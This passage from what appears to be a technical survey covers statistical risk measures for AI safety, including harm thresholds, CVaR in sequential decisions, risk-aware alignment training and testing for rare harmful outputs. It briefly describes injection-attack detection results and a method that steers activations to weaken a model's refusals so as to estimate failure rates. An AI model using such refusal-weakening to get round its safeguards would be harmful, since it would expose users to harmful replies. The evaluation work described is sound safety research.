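Anyone who sets a limit on one kind of error accepts, knowingly or not, some number of errors of another kind for each one prevented. In the chatbot example, lowering the cap on harm from 0.5% to 0.3% raises the minimum share for the cautious version from 50% to 75%, and refusals rise from 9% to 12%. If harmless requests are 99 times as common as risky prompts, the developer refuses about 1,500 more harmless requests for each harmful reply it prevents.

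Advice on choosing limits tends to leave open how to ask people what they accept. Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, propose that developers of language models begin with the stakeholders' tolerance for risk. They suggest fitting a curve to people's answers about hypothetical trade-offs, or using a questionnaire, but leave the choice of method to later work. They want to establish the risk appetite of the business that owns the application, which may not be the party that suffers from its errors. They also translate "at most 5% hallucinations" into a confidence level of 95%, although the tolerable share of errors and the confidence level are separate choices.

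Under Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must ensure that they can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Residual risk is the risk left after the provider has taken its safety measures. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Acceptable Misalignment* that the Act does not fully settle how to reach this judgement. In its risk management framework, the US standards agency NIST deliberately leaves organisations, communities and regulators to set the tolerable level of risk.

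The European duty also does not yet apply to these systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the risk-management duties. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time.

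Van Lier and colleagues offer a standard of their own. They write about robots that keep learning after release, for which nobody can rule out every unwanted action. In their view, the remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited. Probability and severity matter, but so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if it is easy to repair, while a low probability does not excuse a catastrophe.
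- It is justified. The developer must be able to defend in public who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.
- Its assessment is open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe now burns children on hotter summer days, and a robot's surroundings can change in similar ways.

The condition of justification draws on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between acceptance and acceptability. People may accept a technology because they lack information or alternatives, as when a customer has only one supplier, but this does not make its risks ethically acceptable. The same caution applies to every method above that relies on people's answers.

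Risk measures can express part of the first condition, for instance through a cap on CVaR across groups of users. They cannot express the other two, which concern the process behind the limit. Van Lier and colleagues give no numbers, and phrases such as "as far as reasonably possible" leave much of the decision to the developer, who has an interest in releasing the product. The developer can also use openness to revision as an excuse to relax a limit as soon as a model fails it.

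The main argument for fixed numerical limits is that an outsider can check a model against them, and a developer who has published a limit before testing cannot change it afterwards without being noticed. A fixed limit also stops the developer from trading one group's safety for another's convenience. Teh and Goldberg conclude that safety requirements that "must hold without exception" should be constraints on the choice rather than terms in a compromise. In their example, the compromise at $q = 2/3$ would cause 0.37% harm, which exceeds the regulator's cap of 0.30%. Treating the cap as a constraint leaves only shares of 75% or more, and the best of these for the customer is 75%, with 12% refusals. It also prevents the customer from weakening the cap by exaggerating.

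A fixed limit also has drawbacks. It treats 0.30% and 0.31% as completely different, and it covers only the harms that someone thought to count. Like any chance constraint, a cap on the rate of harmful replies also ignores how severe they are. These are reasons to revise a limit from time to time, which need not undermine it. A regulator could tighten the limit at any time in response to new evidence of harm, but otherwise change it only at scheduled reviews, and loosen it only after hearing from a random sample of the people exposed.

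## What changes when a system makes many decisions in a row?

A robot crossing a room or an AI agent repairing software makes many decisions, and the loss that matters is the total over the whole task. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. If the goal is a low expected loss, a developer can work out the best policy backwards from the last decision, because the expected total from any point is the expected loss of the next step plus the expected total after it. This is the Bellman equation, and much of reinforcement learning relies on it. The CVaR of the total loss doesn't satisfy this equation, and a system that minimises CVaR afresh at each step can make choices that conflict with its earlier plan.

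### A plan that the system abandons

Suppose a fair coin flip sends a system to state A or state B. In B it loses nothing. In A it must choose between $x$, which loses 0 or 8 with equal probability, and $y$, which always loses 5. The system minimizes CVaR at level 0.5, the average loss over the worst half of cases.

| When the system judges | CVaR with $x$ | CVaR with $y$ | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
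| Before the coin toss | 4 | 5 | $x$ |
| In state A | 8 | 5 | $y$ |

Before the toss, $x$ means a loss of 8 with probability 1/4 and no loss otherwise, so the worst half of cases has an average loss of 4. In state A, the worst half of the remaining outcomes of $x$ is a loss of 8. The system therefore plans $x$ but then does $y$. A developer who approved the plan because its CVaR was 4 gets a system with a CVaR of 5.

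The level of 0.5 covers different cases at the two moments. From the start, the worst half of cases is all of state A, so CVaR compares $x$ and $y$ by their averages within A, which are 4 and 5. To stick to its original plan, a system therefore has to use level 0 in A, not 0.5. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes the general rule that the level has to change from step to step, depending on what has happened so far.

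A policy is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened by then. This is the definition in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Expected loss passes in the example, since it favours $x$ both before the toss and in A. So does entropic risk, because

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L} \mid A],$$

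and whatever lowers the right-hand average in A also lowers the total. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), entropic risk and its two limits, the mean and the worst case, are under fairly general assumptions the only measures that depend on nothing but the loss distribution and still allow this kind of step-by-step calculation. Of these, only the mean and the worst case are coherent.

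Even a plan that minimizes the worst case at the start can include a choice that doesn't minimize it later, as *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* points out. Suppose state B cost 10 for certain. The worst case at the start would be 10 whatever the system did in A, so a plan to choose $x$ there would count as optimal, although $y$ has the better worst case once the system is in A.

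The same paper also shows that time consistency alone guarantees little. If no other policy is better than a given policy in every case, one can construct measures for the later stages under which the given policy stays optimal. In the coin example, a measure that judged state A only by the cases in which $x$ loses nothing would make $x$ consistent, but anyone worried about the loss of 8 would not want to use it.

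### Nested risk measures

The usual way to get time consistency is to apply the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards:

$$\rho_0\big(L_1 + \rho_1(L_2 + \rho_2(L_3 + \cdots))\big).$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the risk measure given everything up to step $t$. This is a nested risk measure. In the coin example, the system first computes the CVaR in state A, which is 8 for $x$ and 5 for $y$, and then takes the CVaR of that number over the coin toss. The result is still 8 for $x$ and 5 for $y$, so the system both plans and does $y$.

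The nested value of $x$ is the average over the worst quarter of cases, although the level is 0.5 at each step. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) lists this difficulty of interpretation as a drawback of nested measures in general. The dual representation shows where it comes from. CVaR at 0.9 guards against any outcome becoming up to ten times as likely, and nesting allows that increase at every step. A particular sequence of ten events could then become up to ten billion times as likely. (*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes the close connection between nested measures and robust dynamic programming, which plans against the worst probabilities at each step.)

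Nested CVaR can become extremely cautious over long tasks. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which minimizing nested CVaR at 0.9 means accepting a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5. A similar case arises when a loss of 5 occurs only if three safeguards fail one after another, each with probability 0.1. The chance of that loss is one in a thousand, and its ordinary CVaR at 0.9 is 0.05. But nested CVaR treats the failure at each step as certain, so its value is the full 5.

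Nesting also ignores how good and bad steps offset each other. If each of 100 independent steps loses 1 with probability 0.1, the total loss averages 10, and its CVaR at 0.9 is about 15.5. The nested CVaR is 100, the loss if every step went wrong.

### Remembering the loss so far

A developer who wants to keep the CVaR of the total can let the policy depend on the loss so far. This is enough because CVaR can be written as a minimum over a threshold $v$. Once $v$ is fixed, the policy only has to minimise the expected amount by which the total exceeds $v$, and the loss so far determines how much more loss can occur before that happens. In the coin example the best threshold is 0, so the system compares average losses in A and carries out $x$ as planned.

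The right action in a state can depend on what came before. Suppose the threshold for a longer task is 10 and the system reaches state A at the last stage.

| Loss before A | Average excess with $x$ | Average excess with $y$ | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | $y$ |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | $x$ |

The system ranks its options equally while it is far below the threshold, avoids risk when it gets close, and ranks options by their average outcome once it has passed the threshold.

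Lepel and Barakat (2024) prove a general version in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. For any objective that depends only on the distribution of the total reward, a policy that uses the current state, the time and the reward so far can do as well as one that uses the entire history. Adding the accumulated reward to the state is called state augmentation. The result covers CVaR, every spectral measure and human risk.

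Whether the system should stick to $x$ in state A depends on who bears the loss. If one person faces the whole gamble, including the coin toss, the plan made at the start treats that person's total loss as the developer intended. But if the coin decides which of two patients arrives, the patient in state A gains nothing from the other's good luck, and it makes more sense to judge the options in A on their own.

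### Capping costs separately

In safe reinforcement learning, the developer keeps harm apart from the main goal. The policy maximises expected reward while the expected total cost stays below a cap $d$. A common method puts a price $\lambda$ on cost and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - d\big),$$

raising $\lambda$ while the cost is over the cap and lowering it otherwise. For any fixed price, reward minus priced cost is an ordinary sum over steps, so the Bellman equation works again.

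Safe RLHF trains language models in this way, adjusting the safety penalty and the model together. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) introduced a simpler method, SACPO, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. They show that a developer can derive the best policy for reward and safety together from the best policy for reward alone, and so can train for one and then the other, using methods such as DPO.

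Like any limit on an average, a cap on expected cost doesn't rule out rare disasters. It also applies only to the task as a whole. In the coin example, a cap of 2.2 allows $x$, whose expected loss before the toss is 2, but not $y$, whose expected loss is 2.5. If the system applied the same cap again in state A, it would have to reject both. A developer can cap the CVaR of the total cost instead, but then the contradiction over time comes back.

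### Prospect theory over a sequence of choices

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on the prospect-theory value of their results and applied the method to traffic signals. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) describes two ways to extend the theory to many steps. A developer can take the prospect-theory value of the total result or add up the prospect-theory values of the separate steps. Only the second method has a Bellman equation, but it penalizes small ups and downs even if they cancel out. With the 1992 constants, it gives losing 1 and then gaining 1 a value of −1.25.

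Lepel and Barakat therefore use the value of the total reward. Their algorithm runs the policy many times and ranks the runs by total reward. It gives each run a score that combines its value with the weight for its rank, and makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. The number of runs needed to estimate each update grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, whereas for the 2015 method, which tries small random changes to the parameters, it grows with the number itself. On grids from 3×3 to 9×9, the new algorithm scaled better than the 2015 method.

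They also trained policies on two one-step choices. In one, the policy could gain 2 for certain or take an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. In the other, the same amounts were losses.

| Training objective | Gains | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward | gamble | certain loss |
| Exponential utility (risk-averse) | certain gain | certain loss |
| Prospect theory | certain gain | gamble |

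Lepel and Barakat present the last row as a strength, because people often choose this way and neither of the other objectives can reproduce that choice. For a developer who wants to avoid large losses, it is a fault, because the gamble loses more on average (2.5 against 2) and can lose 5.

A policy's attitude to risk can also change partway through a longer task. Suppose the reference point is a total of 0 and the same policy is already 5 ahead when it faces the choice between losses. The certain loss leaves it 3 ahead, while the gamble leaves it either 5 ahead or level. Every outcome now counts as a gain or no change, so the policy takes the certain loss. A policy that has fallen behind gambles, like a person trying to win back losses.

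The evidence from robots is more favourable. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) compared expected reward, CVaR and prospect-theory value for a simulated robot that could trade safety for speed as it moved through a crowd. With suitable settings, maximising prospect-theory value led to fewer bad outcomes than maximising expected reward, and the best outcomes were only slightly worse. The settings matter because, for rare large losses, the value function encourages gambling while the probability weights encourage caution. When losses are likely, both encourage gambling, as in the choice between losses above.

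### Language models one token at a time

A language model also makes a sequence of decisions, one for each token. Chaudhary and colleagues and Liu, Wu and colleagues applied CVaR to the score of a whole response. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it at each token. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, so it already includes the history that state augmentation would otherwise have to add.

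Their method, Ra-DPO, adds a penalty to the loss used in DPO. For each response the penalty uses the sum

$$\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(z \mid s_t)}\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $z$ is a possible next token and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. If $\Phi$ is the mean, this is the KL divergence between the reference model and the new model, added up over tokens. An earlier method, TDPO, uses that version. CVaR, applied to the logarithm as a loss, gives more weight to tokens that the new model has become much less likely to produce. So the "risk" in Ra-DPO is the risk of drifting away from the reference model, and the method can only reduce harm to the extent that the reference model is harmless.

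The models were small, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In a comparison that corrects for response length, Ra-DPO's two versions won 53.9% and 55.7% of the time. The corresponding versions of TDPO won 53.0% and 52.2%, and DPO won 44.7%. Most of the gain over DPO therefore came from working token by token, and less from the risk measure. The paper names both GPT-4 and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the opponent, but it was presumably Pythia, since models this small would not beat GPT-4 more than half the time.

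*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the token-level measure with a separate safety constraint. Its method, RSA, trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety, as SACPO does. One variant deliberately sets a high penalty for harm, then averages the resulting model's parameters with those of the model trained only for helpfulness, so that the penalty doesn't have to be adjusted during training.

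They tested it on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of multi-turn interactions and decides whether each record is unsafe. The results below are for records containing injection attacks, which hide malicious instructions in the material a system reads. The base model was Llama-3-8B. The last row is calculated using counts of 214 safe and 200 unsafe records, inferred from the published percentages.

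| Training | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records cleared | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the base model | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| Ra-DPO with CVaR | 72.5% | 36.4% | 60.3% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA with entropic risk | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| RSA with CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |
| Flagging every record | 100% | 0% | 65.1% |

RSA with CVaR is better than SACPO because it clears more than twice as many safe records and flags almost as many unsafe ones. But it raises a false alarm on half of the safe records, and its F1 score is less than four points higher than that of a program that flags every record.

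### When one early error dominates

R-Judge tests whether a model recognises danger in a record of what happened, and the other tests of Ra-DPO and RSA use written responses. None of these tests shows how a nested measure affects an AI agent that acts over hundreds of steps, where a mistake such as deleting the wrong file can spoil every later step.

The choice of measure matters in the following example. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of making an initial error that causes it to lose 1 at each of the next 99 steps. Another agent has an independent 1% chance of losing 1 at each of those steps.

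| Measure | One early error | Scattered errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CVaR of the total at 0.9 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Nested CVaR at 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The scattered errors almost never add up to more than 6, while the early error causes a loss of 99. Only the CVaR of the total distinguishes the two agents. Nested CVaR multiplies the chance of each small error by ten and adds up the results, as if the small errors tended to happen together.

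This favours measuring the total loss when an agent's early mistakes carry forward, and using a policy that tracks the loss so far. The developer then has to accept that once a bad start has pushed the loss past the threshold, the policy chooses actions by their average outcome. It may then take a gamble that a supervisor who looked only at the steps ahead would stop.

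## How can one test whether a model has the property?

Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot at most one harmful reply in 10,000 requests. To check this, a tester can draw $n$ requests at random from those the chatbot will receive and count the harmful replies. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ independent tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a single failure.

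One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. A test that allows no failures rejects many good models. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. With 100,000 tests, the tester can allow up to four failures at the same confidence, and this chatbot passes more than 99% of the time.

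The same rule applies to VaR, because a limit on VaR is a limit on how often the loss exceeds a threshold. To show that VaR at 0.999 is at most $t$, a tester needs about 3,000 cases with no loss above $t$.

The tests have to be independent. A tester who samples 100 replies to each of 300 prompts has 30,000 replies but may have only 300 independent tests, because a model might always fail on certain prompts and never on others. If none of the replies fails, the tester can conclude only that the model fails on at most 1% of prompts.

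### Why a limit on CVaR needs a largest loss

A model that passes 30,000 tests without a failure could still incur a loss of size $M$ in one case out of 10,000. At level 0.9, such a loss would add $M/1{,}000$ to CVaR. This increase is 0.1 if the largest possible loss is 100, and 1,000 if it is a million. If losses have no upper limit, no number of tests gives a finite bound on CVaR.

When every observed loss is zero, the number of tests needed to show that CVaR is at most $c$ is about

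$$n = \frac{3M}{c\,(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $M = 100$ and $c = 0.1$, this is 30,000 tests at level 0.9 and 300,000 at level 0.99.

Some losses, such as a rating from 0 to 1 or the share of a tumour that a model misses, have a natural maximum. For other losses, the tester can count everything above $M$ as $M$, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss. Assuming a limit on the spread of the losses also works, as it did for contaminated data, if the tester has an independent reason to believe the limit holds.

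### Certifying one setting out of many

Developers often use test data to choose a setting, such as the score above which a filter blocks a reply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure that leaves the trained model unchanged and certifies settings from a list of $N$ candidates. The developer draws up the list in advance and chooses a limit $c$ on the risk and a confidence $1-\delta$. The procedure has three steps:

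1. For each setting, assume that its risk is above $c$.
2. Compute a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability that a setting with a risk above $c$ would produce test results at least this good.
3. Certify every setting whose p-value is at most $\delta/N$.

The probability of certifying any setting that breaks the limit is then at most $\delta$. The developer can pick any certified setting, such as the one that blocks the fewest replies, even when using the same data to choose.

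A longer list of settings requires more tests. If a setting has no failures in $n$ tests, its p-value is $(1-c)^n$, where $c$ is the limit on the failure rate. Certifying it from a list of $N$ settings at confidence $1-\delta$ therefore takes about $\ln(N/\delta)/c$ tests. At a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, that is about 30,000 tests for a list of one setting, 53,000 for ten and 76,000 for a hundred.

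A developer who can guess which settings are safest can avoid this drawback by testing them in order, starting with the most cautious. Each test uses the full $\delta$, and the developer stops at the first setting that fails. The procedure can make a mistake only if it certifies the first setting in the sequence that breaks the limit, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The order must not depend on the test data.

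When losses lie between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues give p-values for the average loss that are valid for any sample size. For unbounded losses they use the normal approximation, which is reliable only in large samples. If one case in 10,000 has a loss of a million and the rest have none, a sample of 1,000 misses the large losses 90% of the time. The tester then estimates both the average loss and its standard error as zero.

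### Controlling the loss on the next case

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the confidence statement with a simpler one about the expected loss on the next case. They assume that each loss is at most $B$ and that a more cautious setting never increases it. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss of setting $\lambda$ on $n$ test cases, the developer picks the least cautious setting for which

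$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le c.$$

To see why this works, imagine someone who can also see the loss on the next case and picks the least cautious setting whose average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $c$. Each case was equally likely to come last, so the expected loss on the last one is also at most $c$. The developer can't see the last loss and counts it as $B$, so they choose a setting at least as cautious. More caution never increases the loss, so the developer's expected loss on the next case is also at most $c$.

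With $B = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and 1,000 cases, the observed average may be at most 0.0991. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, the procedure needs 9,999 cases even if none of them produces a loss, a third of what the rule of three requires. However, the guarantee is weaker, because it averages over all the test samples the developer might have drawn, some of which lead to a setting that breaks the limit.

In an experiment on images of gut polyps, the aim was to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. The data were split at random 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 images for choosing the setting and 781 for checking it. The share missed averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the share missed was above 10% in nearly half of the splits, partly because of chance variation in the 781 images.

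The guarantee depends on the assumption that the loss never rises with caution. A stricter filter lets through fewer harmful replies, but if the loss also counts refusals, it can rise again as the filter tightens. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the limit. One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss, which is less pessimistic but guarantees the limit only as the sample grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. First, losses that never rise with caution make the procedure stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case hardly affects the result. Second, stability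 alone is enough to control the risk.

### Limits on the tail of a language model's replies

Snell and colleagues introduced quantile risk control in 2022 to extend such guarantees to VaR, CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. The method finds upper limits that hold for all the quantiles at once, then averages the limits with the chosen weights. In one version, the limits come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With confidence $1-\delta$, the share of losses below any value differs from the share in the sample by at most

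$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 6,000 cases and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0175. The sample therefore sets no upper limit on losses in the top 1.75% of ranks, so the method assigns them the largest possible loss. These ranks carry 17.5% of the weight in CVaR at 0.9. Even if all 6,000 losses were 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on CVaR would be 0.175, compared with 0.005 from the rule of three. Another version, based on the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter because it allows less error at the extreme ranks.

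Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, adapt the idea to language models. People's ratings of harm are expensive, so a company usually screens replies with a cheap machine score. But a machine score of 0.85 has no fixed meaning in terms of human ratings. Their method finds a cut-off on the machine score that keeps the CVaR of the human ratings within a limit:

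1. Generate several replies to each of $n$ prompts, and collect a machine score and a human rating for every reply.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the replies that score below it and record the worst human rating among them. A higher cut-off can only add replies, so this worst rating never falls as the cut-off rises.
3. Compute the CVaR of the worst ratings over the prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
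4. Choose the highest cut-off for which the result stays within the limit, both there and at every lower cut-off.

In use, the system generates replies to a prompt until one scores below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the machine score is poor, but a poor score leads to a stricter cut-off and more discarded replies. If a fifth of the replies to a prompt pass, the system needs five attempts on average.

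The margin in the third step is $z\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. To get $\sigma$, the tester raises every rating below the VaR to the VaR, takes the standard deviation of the resulting ratings and divides it by $1-\alpha$. If the standard deviation before dividing is 0.1, the margin for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 6,000 prompts is about 0.021.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They generated 40 replies to each with Llama 2 7B and kept up to 32 that were fluent and different from one another. They used 60% of the prompts to find the cut-off and the rest to check it, at CVaR levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and with limits from 0.15 to 0.35. These limits were demanding, since CVaR was still about 0.81 with the worst 1% of results removed and about 0.36 with the worst 10% removed.

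All three ways of computing the bound kept CVaR within the limit on the held-out prompts. The normal margin came closest to the limit and discarded the fewest replies, and its advantage was larger at higher levels. The other two bounds are more conservative because they hold for every weighting of the quantiles at once. The number of discarded replies fell as the rank correlation between machine scores and "human" ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78.

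The "human" ratings, however, came from an existing toxicity classifier, Detoxify, rather than from people, and the machine scores came from versions of it retrained on a biased sample. Real raters disagree with one another and may differ from a machine in less regular ways. Chen and colleagues also promise guarantees for finite samples. The two more cautious bounds have them, but the proof for the normal margin covers only the limit of ever larger samples.

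### Ranking rival forecasts of risk

One can compare two auditors' forecasts of the same model's risk by scoring each forecast against the losses that later occur and preferring the lower average score. Brehmer (2017) explains in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that a fair comparison requires a score whose expected value is lowest when, and only when, the forecast equals the true quantity. A quantity with such a score is called elicitable, and an auditor who wants a low score does best by reporting an honest estimate.

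The mean is elicitable through the squared error. VaR is elicitable through the pinball loss, which for a forecast $x$ and an observed loss $L$ is

$$\begin{cases} \alpha\,(L-x) & \text{if } L > x,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-L) & \text{if } L \le x. \end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, the score penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as much per unit as one that is too high. For model C, whose loss is 10, 1 or 0 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the correct VaR of 1 has an expected score of 0.485. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.585, and a forecast of 10 has one of 0.935.

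CVaR has no such score. In the earlier example of mixed traffic, two versions of a system each have a CVaR of 10 at level 0.9, but an even mixture of them has a CVaR of 14.5. If a valid score existed, a forecast of 10 would have the lowest expected score for each version. It would then also have the lowest expected score for the mixture, because the mixture's expected score is the average of the two, even though the correct forecast for the mixture is 14.5.

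The problem disappears if each auditor forecasts VaR and CVaR together. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, give the general form of the scores for the pair. When CVaR is positive, a simple case for a VaR forecast $v$ and a CVaR forecast $x$ is

$$\ln x + \frac{1}{x}\Big(v + \frac{\max(L-v,\,0)}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

The expected value of the bracket is the function $F(v)$ used to train for low CVaR, so the best $v$ is again the VaR. The expected score is then $\ln x + \mathrm{CVaR}/x$, which is lowest when $x$ is the CVaR.

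However, a joint score ranks the pair rather than the CVaR forecast alone. The table gives expected scores for model C, whose CVaR at 0.9 is 5.5.

| VaR forecast | CVaR forecast | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct) | 5.5 (correct) | 2.70 |
| 1 (correct) | 4 | 2.76 |
| 0 | 5.5 (correct) | 2.89 |

An auditor who reports the wrong CVaR can therefore beat one who reports the correct CVaR. A regulator who cares only about CVaR should examine the two forecasts separately before choosing between the auditors.

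Brehmer notes that some other measures avoid the difficulty or have a similar remedy. Expectiles, which resemble the mean but weight deviations above and below differently, can be both coherent and elicitable. A blend of CVaRs at finitely many levels is elicitable as part of a larger set of forecasts. A tester can still check one model against a CVaR limit, as Chen and colleagues do, because that check does not require ranking competing forecasts.

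### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A language model's replies are random, so a prompt that gets one safe reply may still get a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their safety training. The table compares 10,000 random replies to each request with the single reply the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

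| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead add a vector to the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, then sample from this altered model, which fails more often. They weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 replies and the altered model once in ten, with the same ratio for every harmful reply. Each failure then counts as 1/1,000. Sampling 500 replies from the altered model would produce about 50 failures,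 giving an estimate of $50 \times 0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 from the original would probably produce none.

The estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They are correct on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low if the alteration makes some harmful replies common and leaves others rare. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and an automatic judge of harm. For the rarest failures, even 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm the estimate.

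An estimate for one wording of a request is also a poor guide to the risk from another wording. Angell and colleagues used the model Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the probability of a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B at 0.02% for the original wording and 45% for the worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the typical change, but a service with many users will receive many wordings.

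Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the highest elicitation probability among many requests from a much smaller test. A request's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

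Suppose $-\ln Q$ is 10 at one request in 100 and 8 at one in 1,000. If each tenfold step in rarity multiplies it by 0.8, it should be 6.4 at one in 10,000 and 5.12 at one in 100,000. The four elicitation probabilities $Q$ are then about 0.005%, 0.03%, 0.17% and 0.6%. These forecasts depend heavily on a few noisy estimates. If the second value had been 9 instead of 8, the forecast at one in 100,000 would be 0.07%, about a ninth as high.

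To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast risks at up to several hundred thousand requests. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which does not require sampling replies. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a log-normal distribution to all the test results instead of the ten highest.

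| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Fit to all results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Probability of at least one failure (from 1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very wrong. When the method forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative, and a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

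In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed one half.

The extrapolation fails if the worst requests differ in kind from those in the test. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 0.1% chance of including it, and the ten riskiest ordinary requests give no evidence of it. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and real requests come from the same distribution, and did not study users who adapt their requests to the model's weaknesses. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, but popular services handle billions a day.

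Angell and colleagues combined extreme-value forecasting with their own risk estimates and reported accurate predictions for unseen requests. But they split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request had paraphrases in both the test set and the "unseen" set. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests than for new requests.

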